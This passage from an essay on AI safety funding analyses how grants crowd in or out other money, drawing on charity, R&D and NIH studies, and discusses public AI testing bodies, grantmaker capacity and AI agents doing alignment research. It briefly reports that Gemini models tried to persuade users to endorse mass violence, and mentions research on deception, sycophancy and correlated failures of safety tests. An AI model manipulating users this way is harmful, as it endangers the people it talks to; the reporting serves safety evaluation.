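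A crowded field can therefore be the better choice. Suppose the next dollar does 1 unit of good in a neglected field and 0.5 in a crowded one, and c is still 0.2. If φ is −0.75 in the neglected field and 0.5 in the crowded one, the total is 0.4 for the neglected field and 0.65 for the crowded one. Feng expects the opposite pattern, because money in a little-known area may draw other donors' attention to it, while money in a well-funded area is more likely to duplicate what others would have done. This is plausible, but Feng offers no data, and a very small field may depend on one foundation, which could easily reduce its funding when a second funder arrives.

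The value of c matters as much as φ. If the other funders share the donor's values and already spend their money well, c is close to m and displacing them does almost no harm, because they will find something equally good to fund. Displacing an AI company's safety spending could be much worse. If the company puts the money it saves into building more powerful models, and this increases the risk of catastrophe, c is negative. With c at −0.5 and φ at −0.75, the gift does more harm than good, with a total effect of −0.125.

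Other people's money may also do less good in the field than the donor's own. A company, for example, might fund only the safety research that helps it sell products. If its money does m′ units of good per dollar, the formula becomes m + φ(m′ − c).

### Grants that replace a charity's own fundraising

The clearest evidence of crowding out comes from government grants to charities. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, studied the tax returns of 8,062 American charities from 1985 to 2002. Most provided social services such as housing, food or help finding work. A simple comparison of grants and donations would mislead, because an event like a hurricane leads both the government and private donors to give more. Andreoni and Payne therefore used instrumental variables, a method that isolates changes in grants unrelated to a charity's current popularity.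 In an earlier study, Payne had found no crowding out with a simple comparison and about 50% with this method.

In the 2011 study, an extra $1,000 in grants reduced private donations by $757, which makes φ about −0.76. Donors hardly reacted to the grants. Donations fell mainly because the charities cut their fundraising by $141, and each dollar of fundraising had been bringing in more than five dollars. Including the money saved on fundraising, a charity had only about $380 more to spend on its services.

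These figures vary with the charities in the sample. When Andreoni and Payne left out one type of charity at a time, crowding out ranged from 55% to 77%. When they added environmental charities, it rose to 126%, mostly because of groups that protect natural resources. At that rate, the gift in the first example would slightly reduce total funding. Most earlier studies had found little crowding out, and some had found crowding in.

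For a donor who cares about a whole field, φ is also probably closer to zero than these estimates suggest. Someone who no longer gets letters from one food bank may give to another, in which case the field loses nothing. Andreoni and Payne acknowledged that fundraising can move money between charities, but knew of no estimate of how much it moves.

They estimated that donations would not have fallen if the charities had kept up their fundraising, so a simple remedy may be to make a grant conditional on the charity continuing to raise money elsewhere.

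### Gifts that other donors hear about

Experiments with fundraising letters show how a gift can attract others. *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* (List and Lucking-Reiley, 2002) reports an experiment in which 3,000 households in Florida received letters asking them to help buy computers for a new environmental policy centre at a university. The households were split into six groups of 500, and each group could contribute to one $3,000 computer. Two groups were told that the university had already raised 10% of the price, two were told 33%, and two were told 67%. In each pair, one group was promised its money back if the appeal missed its target.

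| Seed money per computer | Share of households that gave | Average gift | Total from both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 3.7% | $15.42 | $581 |
| $1,000 | 6.4% | $26.12 | $1,668 |
| $2,000 | 8.2% | $39.87 | $3,260 |

Between the top and bottom rows, seed money for the two computers rises by $3,400 and gifts rise by $2,679, so φ is about 0.79. James Andreoni predicted a result like this in 1998. If a project needs a minimum amount, people may give nothing because they expect it to fail. Seed money makes success more likely.

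This φ leaves out the cost of the appeal. After refunds, the letters brought in $4,267, over $1,000 less than the university spent sending them. Such losses are normal when a charity writes to strangers, since it hopes to profit when some of them give again. But a donor who also pays for the appeal should subtract that cost from the benefit of crowding in.

How much a gift attracts from others also depends on how many people hear about it. For Huck and Rasul's *Matched Fundraising* (2010), the Bavarian State Opera wrote to 14,000 opera-goers about a project for disadvantaged children. Some letters mentioned that an anonymous donor had already given €60,000. This raised the average gift from €74 to €132, although about the same share of people gave. With a response rate of about 3.5%, the announcement brought in roughly €2 more per letter. If all 14,000 letters had included it, the €60,000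 would have attracted about €28,000, making φ about 0.5. With 1,400 letters, φ would have been only 0.05.

Other opera-goers read that the donor would use the €60,000 to match their gifts. They gave an average of €101 when the donor added 50 cents per euro and €92 when the donor added a full euro. A donor would attract the most money from people like these by announcing the gift without offering a match. Poorer donors may respond differently. Huck's summary of this research, *Why a Lead Gift Often Beats a Match*, reports that matching raised total giving by 37% in an experiment with 185,000 people in Kyrgyzstan.

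The donor's identity can also affect how much other people give. *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations* (Karlan and List, 2020) describes a mailing by TechnoServe, a charity that helps people in poor countries build businesses and farms, to 61,466 people who had never given to it. Every letter offered two dollars for each dollar given. Half named the Gates Foundation as the source of the money, and half mentioned an anonymous donor. Naming the foundation raised the share of people who gave from 0.84% to 1.06%, and the amount raised per letter from 31 to 44 cents. The effect was about five times as large among people who had given to poverty charities that the foundation supports.

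Karlan and List think the foundation's name worked mainly as a sign of quality, because people assume the foundation investigates charities before funding them. In a separate survey, telling people about the foundation's support raised the share who rated TechnoServe highly from 27% to 35%, though the effect was not statistically significant on a five-point scale. Karlan and List could not rule out that people paid more attention to a famous name or wanted to imitate a celebrity.

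All these experiments involved fairly small gifts, while a few wealthy people and foundations provide much of the philanthropic money for AI safety. The best evidence on donors like these is *A Glimpse into the World of High Capacity Givers* (Levin, Levitt and List), an experiment with more than 5,000 wealthy university donors. They also responded to signs of quality, but the signs affected only how much they gave, not whether they gave, and the response often took longer than is typical of small donors. Someone who looks for further funding from other large donors only a few months after an AI safety grant may therefore miss most of the effect.

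### Public money and company research

Governments have long worried that paying for research and development (R&D) merely saves companies the expense. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) tested this with 23 years of data on 26 industries in the mostly rich OECD countries, and data on French firms from 1980 to 2015. They used changes in military research budgets, which depend largely on wars and politics. When military spending rises, industries such as aerospace get much more public money than those such as textiles, for reasons unrelated to how promising their research is.

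A 10% increase in public R&D spending led companies to increase their own by 5% to 6% in the following year. To convert this percentage effect into dollars, let ε be the percentage change in private spending for each 1% change in public spending. Then

φ = ε × (private spending / public spending)

Moretti and colleagues' preferred estimate of ε for industries is 0.518. In 2002, American aerospace companies spent $5.3 billion of their own money on R&D and received $4.3 billion from the government, which gives a φ of about 0.64, or about 64 cents of extra company spending per public dollar. Among French firms, each public euro attracted €0.85 of private spending. At the average spending levels in the OECD data, each public dollar attracted about six private ones, mainly because companies spent so much more than governments did.

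Moretti and colleagues suggest several reasons for crowding in. Public money can pay for a laboratory that a company then uses for its own projects, produce knowledge that other firms build on, or help firms that struggle to borrow. They add that if specialised engineers are scarce, public money could instead bid them away from private projects.

The table shows total effects, calculated with the formula from the results that allow an estimate of φ, again with m = 1 and c = 0.2.

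| Source | First money | Other people's money | φ | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreoni and Payne | Government grants | Donations to the same charity | −0.76 | 0.39 |
| Huck and Rasul | Lead gift, if announced in 14,000 letters | Gifts from opera-goers | 0.47 | 1.38 |
| Moretti and colleagues | Public R&D money, US aerospace | Companies' own R&D | 0.64 | 1.51 |
| List and Lucking-Reiley | Seed money | Gifts from households | 0.79 | 1.63 |
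| Moretti and colleagues | Public R&D money, French firms | Firms' own R&D | 0.85 | 1.68 |

### Which of these results apply to AI

None of these numbers can be used as φ for AI governance or technical alignment, but some of the mechanisms probably apply there too. An AI safety non-profit that wins a large grant can relax its fundraising, just as a food bank can. It may lose less in donations, because it probably raises less from the general public. But large AI safety funders are more likely than ordinary donors to know who has funded whom, so they may withdraw in direct response to seeing that an organisation has enough money. If they move the money to other good AI safety work, c is high and little is lost.

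Seed money should help most when a project needs a minimum budget, as a new research institute does, and less when an organisation can use any extra dollar. A respected funder's grant may also reassure donors who have no time to vet the recipient. The Gates experiment suggests that this works best with people who already know the funder, so an unknown donor to AI governance should expect fewer other donors to follow.

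The R&D results are most relevant to alignment research with commercial uses. If a public grant pays for a better way to make models follow instructions, companies have good reason to develop it further. They have less reason to build on research into restraining a model that might be acting against them, unless they fear the consequences or a regulator requires it. The money in Moretti and colleagues' study also went largely to companies, while most philanthropic money for alignment goes to non-profits and universities. Multiplying their ε by the ratio of company to philanthropic safety spending therefore would not show that each donated dollar attracts several more. The R&D data include no close equivalent to governance work, since companies rarely fund efforts to regulate them.

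### Philanthropic support for public AI bodies

Governments now have their own teams for testing advanced AI models, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the EU AI Office. According to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), all three need outside expertise to carry out even their basic mandates. Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, made five grants worth about $1.16 million in response:

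- FAR.AI received $500,000 and Apart Research $200,000 to develop and run tests of whether AI models manipulate people, for use by the EU AI Office.
- The EvalEval Coalition received $63,000 for a public dashboard of test results. CAISI has adopted the coalition's standard for recording such results.
- The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, received $100,000 for polling and communications to defend AISI and the UK's other work on AI safety.
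- Future Matters received $301,600 to coordinate about 130 organisations working on AI policy and biosecurity.

The case for the manipulation tests depends on timing. The EU AI Office was due to gain powers to enforce rules on advanced models on 2 August 2026, and Founders Pledge argued that the office lacked the capacity to enforce the standards on manipulation. If nobody else would have paid for the tests in time, the grants displaced no other spending and made the new powers more useful. But an office with a legal duty to enforce standards has a strong reason to pay for tests eventually. If it would have bought the same tests a year later, the $700,000 in grants brought the testing forward by a year and saved the office the same amount.

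Budget rules determine what happens to those savings. If the office can keep them to spend on testing for other dangers, c may be 0.9 when m is 1, and even complete displacement (φ = −1) leaves the grants worth 0.9 units per dollar. If the savings go back into the general EU budget, c may be 0.2, and the grants are worth only 0.2 units per dollar. Before paying for work that a public body has a duty to do, a donor should therefore ask whether the body keeps what it saves.

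Co-funding doesn't reveal φ either. Founders Pledge's own fund provided half of the $200,000 for Apart Research, and members of its community gave the other half. The members might have given their half to Apart Research anyway, or to something just as good, so we can't conclude that each dollar from the fund attracted another.

Joint research funds, which a government institute and private donors both pay into, raise the same problem. Suppose the institute puts in $6 million and donors put in $4 million. If the institute had planned to spend $10 million and cut its share once the donors offered to help, φ is −1. If it had planned to spend $3 million and doubled this to attract partners, φ is 0.75. The announcement of a $10 million fund would look the same in both cases.

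The grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience pays for polling, which tests no models, so nearly all its value depends on its effect on government funding for model testing. Suppose a testing institute costs $80 million a year, and a $100,000 grant raises the chance that it survives the year by half a percentage point. The grant then preserves an expected $400,000 of public spending, so φ is 4. If public testing does 1 unit of good per dollar and the government's alternative uses do 0.2, the grant is worth 3.2 units per dollar. If it raises the chance of survival by only a twentieth of a percentage point, it is worth 0.32 units per dollar. Founders Pledge argues that defending these institutions costs far less than rebuilding them would. That is a good reason to take seriously the possibility that the grant protects public funding, but it isn't evidence of how much a poll improves their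 chance of survival.

Non-profits can displace each other too. Founders Pledge reports that when Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model, dozens of organisations each had to follow the news and decide how to respond, which led to duplicated work and contradictory messages. Future Matters aims to reduce this duplication. It also runs two international coordination groups that other organisations handed over because they could not sustain them. In a narrow sense, the grant to Future Matters replaces what the previous hosts were spending. This is harmless if those hosts now spend the money on work that only they can do.

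### Company safety teams

Outside research sometimes leads a company to do more. The non-profit FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini models would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though they refused direct requests for the same thing. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance rate on these topics by more than 50 percentage points, according to Founders Pledge. FAR.AI's work seems to have attracted effort from a much larger organisation.

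It is still hard to say how much of Google's effort was additional. By mid-2026, Google was the only major AI company whose published safety framework formally tracked manipulation, so it might eventually have built such tests without FAR.AI, unless FAR.AI's findings drew its attention to the problem. Its engineers may also have put off other safety work to build the tests, in which case c was not much lower than m. Founders Pledge funds FAR.AI, so it has a reason to highlight successes like this one. The same result might have been harder to get from a company with less interest in the problem.

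Outside work can also save a company money. If non-profits test its models for free, a company that would have paid for the tests to protect its reputation may decide not to. The risk of displacing company spending seems greatest for routine tests that a company needs before it can sell a product. It is smaller for research that no company would pay for, or for tests whose value depends on the tester being independent.

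The effect of a staff move also depends on how the old employer responds. Suppose a non-profit hires a researcher from a company's safety team. If the company replaces her with someone new to the field, the field gains a person. If it leaves the post empty, φ is −1 in terms of people, and the move helps only if she does more good in her new job. When a company hires from a non-profit, donors may have paid for training that the company would otherwise have provided. But the researcher may also gain access to models that outsiders can't study, and more influence over how the company uses them. We therefore learn little about crowding in or out by counting people who change employers unless we also check who fills their old posts.

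### Whether governance attracts alignment spending, and the reverse

Governance work attracts technical spending most directly through rules that require testing. Suppose a law makes five companies each spend $10 million a year on safety tests, when they would otherwise have spent $6 million each. The law adds $20 million a year. If advocates spent $2 million on a campaign that had a 5% chance of causing the law to pass, they attracted an expected $1 million a year, or 50 cents a year for every dollar they spent. Over four years that adds up to $2 for every dollar, so φ is 2.

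The EU's rules already seem to have attracted a little outside funding, since the grants to FAR.AI and Apart Research paid for technical work that the EU AI Office needed. But the money came from donors who care about AI risk, so much of it might have gone to other safety work anyway. The tests only measure dangerous behaviour, although they may push companies to make their models safer.

Mandatory tests can displace better research. If companies take half of the extra $20 million from their own alignment research, safety spending rises by only $10 million a year. The other $10 million moves from research to compliance, which is a loss if the required tests are poor. Founders Pledge warns that, without better methods, mandates can produce "the appearance of safety rather than the substance". Advocacy may also lead opponents of regulation to spend more, which reduces the chance that a law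 passes.

Alignment research can help governance in return. Legislators can more easily require a test that already exists, and a striking result such as FAR.AI's gives regulators something specific to look for. This raises the value of governance work (m) whether or not it brings in more money. But technical progress could reduce support for regulation if it convinces politicians that companies have the problem under control.

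The two fields also share funders. A foundation with a fixed budget for AI safety that gives more to governance must give less to something else, which may well be alignment. Alignment spending can therefore fall as governance spending rises, even if neither kind of work makes the other less useful. If the foundation had already balanced its grants well, c is close to m and the shift does little harm.

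### How to measure φ in AI safety

No study appears to estimate φ for AI governance or technical alignment, or for the effect of one on the other. Researchers could get a first estimate by using grantmakers' scores to make the comparison that Thomas-Walters proposed for training programmes. They would compare how much organisations just above and just below the cut-off raised from other sources over the next three years. Suppose those just above it received $200,000 from the grantmaker and raised $300,000 elsewhere, while those just below it raised $350,000 elsewhere. Then φ for each organisation's income would be −0.25. To estimate φ for the whole field, researchers would also have to find out where the missing $50,000 went.

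Funders could also run an experiment. A foundation could choose at random which grants to announce immediately and which to announce a year later, then compare how much other funders gave to each group in the meantime. Keeping the grants the same size would isolate the effect of the announcement. Researchers could also use changes in a foundation's wealth that have nothing to do with AI safety, as Moretti and colleagues used military budgets. For example, if a foundation cut its grants because shares it owned fell in price, researchers could see whether other funders gave more to make up for it.

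Measuring the response of governments and companies would require different records. A public testing body could publish its planned budget, and what it would cut without outside money, before it accepts that money. Companies could report each year how many people work on safety, what kind of work they do and how many of that year's safety hires came from outside the field. Researchers could then compare safety spending before and after a new testing rule, in companies the rule covers and in smaller ones it exempts, although the largest AI companies differ from the rest in many other ways.

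Even with these records, the estimates would be rough, because the field has only a few large funders and public testing bodies. In the meantime, a grantmaker can ask an applicant and its other funders what they will do if it doesn't make the grant. They have an incentive to say that nobody else will pay, so the grantmaker should keep their answers and check them against what later happens to the projects it turns down.

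## Inputs that money cannot quickly buy

Attracting other people's money to a field helps only if the field has enough qualified people to turn it into work. Economists call money and qualified people complementary inputs because each achieves little without enough of the other. The neglectedness formula has a single W, which people usually count in either dollars or staff, and the choice can change which field looks more neglected.

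### When one input runs out first

In the simplest model, output depends on whichever input runs out first:

output = the smaller of (qualified people) and (budget / cost per person)

Suppose a field has 100 qualified people, who each cost $200,000 a year in salary, equipment and office space, so together they can use $20 million. If the field has $30 million, $10 million goes unspent and an extra dollar adds nothing to output. One more qualified person, however, raises output by 1%, and the field already has the money to hire them. It can keep adding people this way until it has 150, who would use the full $30 million.

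A second field might have 150 qualified people but only $15 million, enough to employ half of them. Measured in dollars, it is twice as neglected as the first field, so a donor should give to it, but a graduate should work in the first field, which is 1.5 times as neglected when measured in people. The first field is understaffed and needs recruitment and training, while the second is underfunded and needs donations. Neglectedness should therefore be measured separately for each input, because an average of the two would mislead both the donor and the graduate.

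Few real fields are this rigid, because money spent on assistants or better equipment can partly replace people. *A formalization of negelectness and it’s implications*, an EA Forum post, gives an invented example in which output is 100 × √(labour × capital). The table adds the extra output from one more unit of each input.

| Field | Labour | Capital | Output | Next unit of labour adds | Next unit of capital adds |
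|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 10 | 100 | 3,162 | 158 | 16 |
| Carbon dioxide emissions | 30 | 30 | 3,000 | 50 | 50 |

Work on emissions has 60 units of resources in total and work on malaria nets has 110, so emissions look more neglected. Extra capital does achieve about three times as much on emissions as on malaria nets, but an extra worker achieves about three times as much on malaria nets.

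How much the imbalance matters depends on how easily one input can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is 0 in the rigid model and 1 in the post's example. If people and money carry equal weight, then

value of the next person / value of the next $200,000 = (people the budget could employ / people available)^(1/σ)

In the understaffed field, the budget could employ 150 people, but only 100 are available. One more person is worth 1.5 times as much as another $200,000 if σ is 1, and about five times as much if σ is 0.25.

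Substitution gets easier with time. Feng points out that donors can move money quickly, whereas skills vary from person to person and take time to develop, so shortages of people tend to last. Suppose the understaffed field spends $5 million of its unspent money on training 50 people for two years. In the third year it can use its whole budget, so extra money is valuable again. A donor willing to wait can therefore sensibly give to an understaffed field, provided the money pays for training and the field has enough experienced people to teach.

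### When research money raises pay

Higher pay is the quickest way to attract more people, but it can be an expensive one. If everyone in a field earns the same, and a 1% rise in pay brings in e% more people, then

cost of one more person = pay × (1 + 1/e)

If researchers are paid $200,000 and the elasticity of their supply (e) is 0.5, hiring one more costs $600,000, of which $400,000 goes to raises for existing researchers. If e is 2, the total is $300,000.

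Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that a significant share of extra US government R&D money goes into raising scientists' pay, because most R&D spending is pay and the supply of scientists responds little to higher wages. He estimated that the usual figures for the effectiveness of R&D policy may therefore be 30% to 50% too high. Pay rose most for defence-related scientists, such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, an article about the study, reports that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, did not benefit. That pattern supports Goolsbee's explanation, since a general boom should have raised pay for all these groups.

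Firms without government contracts also had to pay their engineers more, and Goolsbee concluded that public money directly crowds out private research. Anyone who measures crowding in by company spending therefore has to check how much of the increase is higher pay. Pay could rise in the same way, on a small scale, in AI safety if one well-funded non-profit raises salaries and the others have to match them.

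A field of a few hundred people should still find recruits more easily than a whole national profession. Alignment organisations can hire from the far larger machine learning workforce, which makes e higher for them than for American physics. In the long run, higher pay should also draw more students into a profession, if universities have room to train them. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, argued that the American government had subsidised demand for scientists without considering whether the education system would supply them.

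### The doubling of the NIH budget

Between 1998 and 2003, Congress raised the annual budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. After inflation, the budget grew 76%, compared with 40% over the whole previous decade. Growth then stopped, and by 2007 the budget was worth 6.6% less than in 2004 after inflation. Freeman and Van Reenen studied the effects in *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009).

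Laboratories responded by hiring postdocs, the junior researchers who do most of the hands-on work, while the number of lab heads barely changed. Many of the new postdocs came from abroad, so laboratories could use the money to hire extra people quickly, but it could not create senior posts for them as quickly. About three-quarters of postdocs in the 1970s went on to academic jobs. Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20% to 30% of the larger number in the 2000s to do so.

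The table shows what happened to the NIH's main grants for individual researchers and their teams.

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awards to first-time applicants | 1,484 | 1,720 | 1,384 |
| Their success rate | 21.3% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Awards to previously funded applicants | 4,782 | 5,730 | 4,677 |
| Their success rate | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

By 2006, a field that had been short of senior people was short of money. The NIH had about twice as many dollars as in 1998 but made slightly fewer of these awards. Applications had risen by more than 40%, partly because researchers who feared rejection submitted several proposals.

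Clear evidence that the doubling of the NIH budget produced more science is hard to find. American biomedical publications grew at much the same rate as before. Jacob and Lefgren compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with those who narrowly missed one, and found that winning had only a small effect on how much they published. The grants dated from 1980 to 2000, so most came before the doubling, and some of the scientists who missed out may have found money elsewhere. Freeman and Van Reenen acknowledged that nobody knows what would have happened without the doubling, or whether the papers got better. They also acknowledged that most scientists believed it had sped up discovery.

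Some of the trouble would have arisen even if the budget had never shrunk. If a share δ of a field's researchers leave each year, the number of newcomers it needs is

newcomers = this year's researchers − (1 − δ) × last year's researchers

If a field of 100 people loses 5% of its members a year but still grows by a net 20 people a year until it reaches 200, it takes in 29 newcomers in the last year of growth, 20 to expand and nine to replace those who leave. After that it needs only ten a year to stay at 200, so a training system built for that final year would turn out almost three times as many people as the field has openings for.

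Freeman and Van Reenen recommended steady growth, because doubling the pace of expansion more than doubles the disruption. If disruption rises with the square of the number of people added in a year, hiring 100 people at once causes five times as much as hiring 20 a year for five years. But the slower route yields 200 fewer person-years of work over those five years. People who expect dangerous AI systems within a decade might reasonably accept the disruption, while people who expect them much later have less reason to. Either way, a funder who starts a boom should plan for the year it ends, for instance by setting aside money to support good researchers between grants.

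### What is scarce in technical alignment

Alignment research needs people who can choose a promising problem, supervise others and recognise when an approach has failed. These research leads often also mentor newcomers, so a shortage of them slows current research and limits the supply of future leads. Donors can free some of their time by paying for managers and assistants, but newcomers still need years to gain the experience to lead research themselves.

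Many experiments also need computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress on AI software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

In a model of research inside AI companies, doubling labour alone raises progress by 46%, doubling computing power alone raises it by 37%, and doubling both doubles it. Conceptual work on alignment needs much less computing power. Still, donors can rent computers far more quickly than they can train research leads.

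Money cannot buy access to the most advanced models, because the companies that own them decide who sees what. Between August and October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's staff saw internal data and interviewed about 15 employees but did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

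A change in company policy or a law could have given METR the right to publish that evidence, but a bigger budget would not have. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Governance work that secured such access at every company would give alignment researchers something their own funders can't buy.

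### What is scarce in AI governance

Governance depends even more on inputs that take years to build. People have to know how a committee works before they can draft a bill it might pass, and officials need repeated dealings with an adviser before they trust that adviser's judgement. An older 80,000 Hours career guide, *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, described the first few years as a time to learn how government works and meet key people in the field, and advised against pushing a specific proposal during that time. A donor can pay a think tank to double its staff this year, but most of the new hires will need longer to develop useful contacts.

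Officials' attention is scarce in a different way, because advocates compete for it. Suppose an official can spend ten hours a month on AI policy and ten groups already get an hour each. An eleventh group will mostly take time from the other ten. It adds something only if its advice is better than what it replaces, or if it persuades the official to shift time from other subjects to AI policy.

In 2017, a shortage of clear questions seemed to be what limited AI policy work most. Carrick Flynn, who managed the AI strategy programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* that the field's central questions were so entangled and poorly defined that most policy work had to wait. He thought it was too early to say whether there should be a national AI laboratory or strict liability for accidents, and that lobbying for the wrong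 answer would be hard to undo. The field needed what he called "disentanglement research", which turns a confused topic into questions that other people can study. Few people were good at it, and nobody knew how to identify them in advance.

Very few people worked on AI policy at the time, so the formula would have given the next person's contribution a very high value. But Flynn expected that a large majority of those who wanted to help, even very talented people, would struggle to contribute directly. He advised them to build skills and reach influential positions for when the questions became clearer. By contrast, one person who made progress on disentanglement might create work for dozens or hundreds of others. Institutions also lacked capacity, and his own institute had four operations jobs to fill. This was one recruiter's judgement, but he was well placed to see how many able applicants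 the field could not use.

The post is now labelled "No longer endorsed", and the situation has changed a good deal. The EU AI Office and the British and American testing bodies now need specific things, such as reliable tests for manipulation, and lawyers and engineers can work on these without first settling the field's deepest questions. People still disagree about liability and about how to prevent an arms race. But a lack of clear questions is no longer a good general reason for a policy specialist to wait. A lack of expertise or access is now more likely to hold the work back.

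### AI systems as alignment researchers

Donors can now buy some research labour without hiring anyone, by paying to run AI agents. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and inventing facts. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip, saw its benchmark scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For every failure, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

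Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost only about $4 an hour, not counting the chips used for training, while the researchers were paid $150. At $4 an hour, the idle $10 million in the understaffed field would buy 2.5 million hours of agent work, as many hours as 1,250 people work in a year.

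Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment with a similar result on the more open-ended problem of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. A team of agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

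In both experiments, people chose the problem and decided how to score the answers. Chen and colleagues found that agents did no better when they started from a researcher's idea, so human guidance added little once the agents had a score to improve. But *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that when agents were creating benchmarks, people still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. Human researchers therefore seem most useful for deciding what to measure.

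Much of alignment has no reliable score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that the hardest tasks are those where human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a test on a weaker model implies about a stronger one. If agents learn from human approval, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents built from the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose five safety tests would each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. All five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases if their errors are independent, but one time in five if they share a flaw and always fail together. In the second case, a reviewer who assumes independence will be far too confident.

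Cheap agents can therefore make experienced researchers more valuable. Suppose one person can properly check the work of ten agents. A field of 100 people can then use 1,000 agents. However cheap agents become, the field can use more of them only by adding people, each of whom can check another ten. Kwa has applied the same reasoning to AI companies. If coding takes half of a team's time and nothing can speed up the rest, even instant coding can only double the team's output. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, and the company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up.

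Agents also raise the value of computing power. In Greenblatt's model, ten times as much research labour with the same computers brings only about 3.5 times as much progress. This helps explain a disagreement over METR's findings. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Tadepalli puts that share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive also has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power.

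Alignment research can now use more money, but not equally in all areas. Small experiments on known failures can absorb a great deal, while experiments on the most advanced models still need a company's permission, as when Chen and colleagues used one Claude model to train an unreleased version of another. The unreleased version reached an alignment score of 65%, close to the 72% of the version Anthropic released. For people choosing careers, a shortage of alignment researchers is now a weaker reason to train for well-specified experimental work, which agents do cheaply, and a stronger reason to learn to define problems and judge the results.

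### AI systems in policy work

AI can also draft a briefing, compare two bills or summarise hundreds of responses to a consultation. This helps a small group that could not afford a legislative lawyer, although the group still needs one to check the result. But the automated alignment researchers succeeded by trying about 150 methods and scoring each within hours, whereas an advocate may get one serious attempt at a bill in a legislative session and may wait years to learn whether the law worked. Most important policy judgements are of the kind that Bowkis and colleagues expect to be hard to automate.

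Using AI to draft briefings more cheaply doesn't give officials more time to read them. If every group can produce ten times as many briefings, an official with ten hours a month to read will get through a smaller share of them, and will probably rely more on advisers they already trust. AI would then make reputation and access scarcer relative to written work. A donor who wants to help governments use more of this work may do better to pay for technically trained people inside government, who can read the briefings and act on them. That takes longer than renting computers because each person has to learn the job.

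## Grantmaking capacity and unspent money in AI safety philanthropy

Most large donors rely on grantmakers to find projects, investigate them and recommend which to fund. A field's vetting capacity is the amount of money its grantmakers have the time and knowledge to place well. If donors offer more than this, some money goes unspent while good projects remain unfunded. The field then looks less neglected if we count the money committed to it than if we count the money that reaches projects.

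### How a grant gets made

At Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, some grants begin with an application. A grantmaker reads it, questions the applicant, often suggests changes to the plan or budget, and recommends a decision to someone more senior. Other grants renew support for an organisation that the staff already know, which can be quick. The slowest grants fund work that nobody has applied to do. Staff have to identify the gap, recruit a founder and help start the project, as Muehlhauser (2026) explains in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. This takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, and Coefficient Giving closed one of its calls for proposals to free staff for this work.

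Approval can be fast. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after first talking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who is setting up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for him. Grantmakers also spend time advising grantees, writing strategy papers and hiring colleagues. Julian Hazell, who left Coefficient Giving's AI governance team in early 2026, guessed that such work had taken a third of his time.

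When staff time is scarce, it affects which projects get money. Suppose a funder's bar is 1 unit of good per dollar, meaning that it won't fund anything less cost-effective. The gain from an hour of a grantmaker's time is then

gain per hour = size of grant × (good per dollar − bar) / hours needed

| | New researcher | Renewal for an established group |
|---|---|---|
| Size of grant | $50,000 | $10 million |
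| Good per dollar | 3 | 1.2 |
| Hours needed | 20 | 100 |
| Gain per hour | 5,000 | 20,000 |

The funder should deal with the renewal first, although each dollar would do 2.5 times as much good with the researcher. If the staff never reach the researcher's application, she will reasonably conclude that the field is short of money, even though the funder ends the year with money it could not grant. A small donor who already knows her work could fund her without a long investigation.

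### Earlier shortages of vetting and of money

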